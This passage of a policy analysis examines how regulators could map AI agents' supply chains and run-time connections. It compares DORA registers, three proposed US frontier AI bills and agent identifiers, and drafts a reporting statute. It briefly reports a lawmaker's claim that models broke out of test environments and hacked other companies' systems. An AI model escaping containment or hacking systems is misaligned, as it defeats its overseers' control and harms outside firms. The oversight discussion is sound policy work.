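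Computing thresholds leave a different gap because they measure how much computation went into training a model, not how many firms rely on it. A vendor that trains no models can supply agents to 40 banks without reaching any threshold, while the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have required a report from a developer that had trained an enormous model but sold it to nobody. Lawmakers are still taking this approach. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) notes that a federal proposal circulating in June focused on developers of powerful models and did not directly cover most firms that deploy AI.

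### Divided sectors, firms and agencies

The strongest reporting rules cover only finance. Suppose the vendor sells the same agent to a hospital, which uses it to pay for medicines. In the EU, the bank lists the vendor, developer and host in its DORA register, but the hospital doesn't have to file one. If the model goes offline, financial supervisors can count the banks that depend on it, but health officials have to contact hospitals to find out which ones do. In the US, officials would have to contact the banks too, because the Bank Service Company Act requires a bank to report the vendor but not the vendor's suppliers.

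The AI Act's supplier duties apply in every industry, but the information stays with the firms. With little extra work, the EU could make developers send the authorities a copy of the documents they give vendors, though those documents don't name any customers.

Few of the powers make firms create records. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act is the broadest of those that do. The FTC can demand a report but has no express power to make a firm start logging. DORA makes banks create a register of contracts, and the UK makes designated suppliers map the resources behind their services. Neither the register nor the map would include the payee's agent.

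No public body is responsible for combining the information that different agencies collect. Suppose the Office of Financial Research knew which vendors the largest banks used, the FTC knew which developers those vendors used, and Commerce knew where the models ran. Together they would have links 1 to 3 for each of those banks, but confidentiality rules would largely stop them from combining their lists. In the EU, financial supervisors can combine DORA registers, but the AI Act's limits on keeping data make it hard for authorities to combine what they learn under that Act.

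The Financial Stability Board has worked on this problem internationally, though it can't compel firms to report anything. Its 2025 report on monitoring AI in finance suggested indicators that authorities could use to track firms' reliance on AI suppliers. The same year, the Board published FIRE, a common format for reporting operational incidents. If a British and a German bank used FIRE to report the same outage, their supervisors could compare the reports field by field.

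### The three federal bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, compares three frontier AI bills from members of the US Congress: the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. All three would give officials much more new information about developers than about the firms that use agents.

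The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the act on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors. It went to two House committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised version, with the full text to follow, Targeted News Service reported. Hashim and colleagues describe the revision as the least prescriptive of the three bills, with no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined the revision.

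The July version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would create a registry of developers. It would apply to companies that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, over the previous three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. They would have to register each year with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and give their names, addresses and contacts. A privately held developer would also have to name everyone who owned 5 per cent or more of it. Operating a frontier model without registering would cost $10,000 a day. The registry would not show the government which vendors had built agents on a developer's model.

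Other parts of the July bill could produce some information about connections:

- Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and the Under Secretary could add to the required contents by regulation. A regulation could ask which outside systems and agents the model had contacted.
- A developer would have to publish a new report when it added a feature that called for a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk. Connecting a model directly to payment systems might be such a feature.
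- The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". It could see any records it reasonably needed, and would report to the Under Secretary at least every six months.

These provisions all have limits. A critical safety incident means theft of, or unauthorised access to, a model's weights, loss of control, certain kinds of deception, or harm from a catastrophic risk. The misdirected payments in the March 2027 example would not qualify. The published report would cover a model's intended uses and restrictions, not its customers. The outside organisation might check a sample of the tools customers connect to a model, but only to judge whether the developer manages catastrophic risk well enough.

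The Under Secretary could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it, so a later regulation could relieve some developers of their duties but couldn't extend those duties to the payment agent's vendor or the bank. If the table included the bill, the links to the developer and the host would count as arguable, since the outside organisation might need to see those contracts. The links to the company register and the payee's agent would be arguable only after a serious incident, and the bill would not reach the bank's link to its vendor.

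Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Like the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act would rely on independent organisations to evaluate models. A licensing regulator could reasonably ask an applicant which cloud companies will host and resell its model, which would help with link 3. But the approval requirement, like any duty tied to a model's release, would reveal little about links 1, 4 and 5.

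The draft SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service, goes further. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. If the evaluators could also examine the requests customers send to a model, they might see which tools agents call most often. But the law might not let them use those requests to map agents' connections, since their main job would be to check models against the government's safety standards.

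The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That liability could lead firms to keep records even without a reporting duty. If a payment agent sent a customer's money to the wrong account, the developer would want to prove that a garbled message from the florist had caused the error, so it might require vendors to keep logs. But a developer that expected its own logs to help the other side might keep fewer of them.

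In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs defended the proposal by pointing out that companies' models had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. Those attacks used connections that the models made at run time. The sponsors' main remedies are safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency from the leading laboratories. These are better suited to a model escaping from a laboratory than to a fault spreading between two ordinary businesses.

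Some of the groups lobbying Congress have the same priorities. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organisations cited "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" (ARI, 2026). They asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits of models, but not for a record of which agents deal with one another.

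Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, but the Commerce Secretary would get the power to issue emergency halting orders almost at once. If the president signed the act on 1 March 2027, most measures would take effect in September 2028. All three proposals will lapse if they are unfinished when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors could then reintroduce them, which would be a good opportunity to add a section on connections.

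### Registries and identifiers for agents

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, examines three ways to observe agents more directly: identifiers that show which agent is involved in an interaction, real-time monitoring, and logs of agents' activity. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and others propose giving each running instance of a system an identifier and making information about that instance available to whoever deals with it. They consider such identifiers most warranted where a system could have a large effect on the world, for example by making financial transactions.

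An identifier would help most with link 5. At present, the bank may record only the internet address of whatever contacted its agent. With an identifier, it could record the florist's agent, the product it runs on and the firm responsible for it. If the florist's software recorded the bank's agent in the same way, an investigator could match the two logs.

A registry links an identifier to an operator, much as a vehicle registry links a number plate to an owner, but it doesn't show which systems the agent has connected to. The FRONTIER Act's registry would cover only developers, and the chip registry that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2024 would cover only hardware. A firm can start thousands of copies of an agent in a day, so registering products and the firms that operate them would be more practical than registering every agent.

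Neither measure would work well against fraud, because a criminal can leave out an identifier or copy someone else's. Banks could refuse to deal with agents that had no verifiable identifier, but this would also shut out small traders who run free software on their own machines. A large platform or a government could also use identifiers to follow a person's dealings across services. Chan and colleagues discuss this privacy risk and how such measures could concentrate power.

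### What a new statute could specify

A statute could close the gaps without requiring firms to record every contact. The table sets out one possible design, using the nine parts of a reporting power.

| Part | Draft provision |
|---|---|
| Who may demand | One named agency, which must first use data that other regulators hold |
| Addressee | Firms whose agents move money, control equipment or change records in outside systems; their vendors; and the developers and hosts behind those vendors |
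| Trigger | The volume or value of what a firm's agents do, whatever computing power went into the model |
| Content | Vendor, model version and host; the outside services and agent products that the firm's agents contact most, or could not work without; no messages and no names of individuals |
| Frequency | Within 30 days of a change of supplier; every quarter for run-time connections |
| Recipient | The named agency, which combines the reports and may pass relevant results to other regulators |
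| Confidentiality | The agency publishes totals only, but may warn firms that share a weak point |
| Sanction | A daily fine based on turnover, court orders, and penalties for false reports |
| Statutory purpose | Finding shared dependencies and tracing failures between firms' AI systems |

The statute would also make covered firms keep full logs for six months and hand over the relevant part after an incident. Quarterly summaries are enough to find a service that many firms use, and investigators need the full logs only to trace a particular fault.

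The summaries matter because they would leave the agency with far fewer records to sort than full logs would. Suppose 50 banks each make 15,000 payments a day through agents, and each payment involves two outside contacts. Full logs would contain 1.5 million contacts a day, or 135 million in a 90-day quarter. If each bank reported only the 50 services and agent products that its agents contacted most, the agency would receive 2,500 entries. It could sort them in an afternoon if all the banks used the same names for the services and products.

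For the payment agent, the bank would report the vendor, the vendor would report the model version, and the developer would report the host. The bank would also list the company register if the agent used the register often or could not pay without it. The florist would be too small to appear by name. But if thousands of small firms used the same billing agent, the bank would list that product. If a faulty update then made every copy send garbled invoices, the agency would know which other banks to warn, even if no single bank's losses were large enough to trigger an incident report.

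The agency could use legal entity identifiers for companies to match the reports, but it would need to create codes for agent products and model versions. The statute should therefore let it issue these codes before the first reports are due.

In a US version, Congress would need to state clearly that firms outside finance and defence must report and keep logs. The law should also exempt contacts that would reveal a journalist's sources or a charity's donors. The new Commerce regulator in the three bills could receive the reports, though it would have to learn about payments and hospitals as well as models. The Office of Financial Research has more experience with standing data collections but no authority outside finance.

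If the payee were abroad and beyond the statute's reach, the bank could still report its own side of the contact.

### The case against a new mandate

Opponents can first object to the cost. If 1,000 firms each spent as long on these reports as the Commerce Department expected for its 2024 proposal, the reports would cost about $17 million a year at $50 an hour. That figure leaves out new software and the work of correcting errors. The 2024 DORA trial suggests that errors could be common, since most of the registers failed at least one check even though financial firms already knew who most of their direct suppliers were.

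Fewer fields and better codes would avoid some of these errors. The agency could also start with a voluntary pilot, as the Office of Financial Research did with repo, and drop questions that firms interpret differently. Reporting would still burden a small vendor more than a large bank. The agency could reasonably exempt small vendors if their customers reported using them, because it could then question only the few that many firms relied on.

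Another objection is that the links change too fast for quarterly reports. This is a good argument against requiring a complete list of contacts, but a weaker one against requiring a list of the main dependencies. Those probably change more slowly, because a bank has to retest its agent before it changes models. Officials couldn't use a quarterly list to track a fault as it spreads, but they could use it to find out whom to call.

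A complete map would also be valuable to an attacker, because it would identify the suppliers whose failure would do the most damage. The agency could reduce the harm from a theft by storing the bank, vendor and host records separately and combining them only for specific studies. Some risk would remain, which is another reason to leave the full logs with firms.

The hardest objection to a new statute to answer is that existing laws already give regulators enough power, which is largely true in finance. EU supervisors have the registers, UK regulators can question designated suppliers, and the Office of Financial Research could ask the largest US banks about their payment agents next year if it had the staff. Section 6(b) orders to nine vendors could cover other industries. A new statute might take longer to pass than any of these inquiries would take to finish.

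But these powers don't create a standing duty to report outside finance. The FTC could find out which hospitals a vendor supplied in one quarter, but the hospitals would not have to keep logs for the next. Section 705 can require records, but only where there is a connection to national defence and only if Congress keeps renewing it. Other rules stop agencies from combining the answers they receive, and more inquiries would not change that. Relaxing those rules would be the least burdensome reform, because Congress could do it without imposing any new reporting duty.

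An FTC study of vendors would also help lawmakers decide whether the larger mandate is justified. If it found that banks and hospitals mostly restrict their agents to a fixed list of contracted services, registers of contracts would cover most of the important connections, and lawmakers could extend those registers to other sectors instead. If it found that agents at many large firms choose the same few free services at run time, the registers would miss those services, and the case for quarterly reports and compulsory logs would be much stronger.
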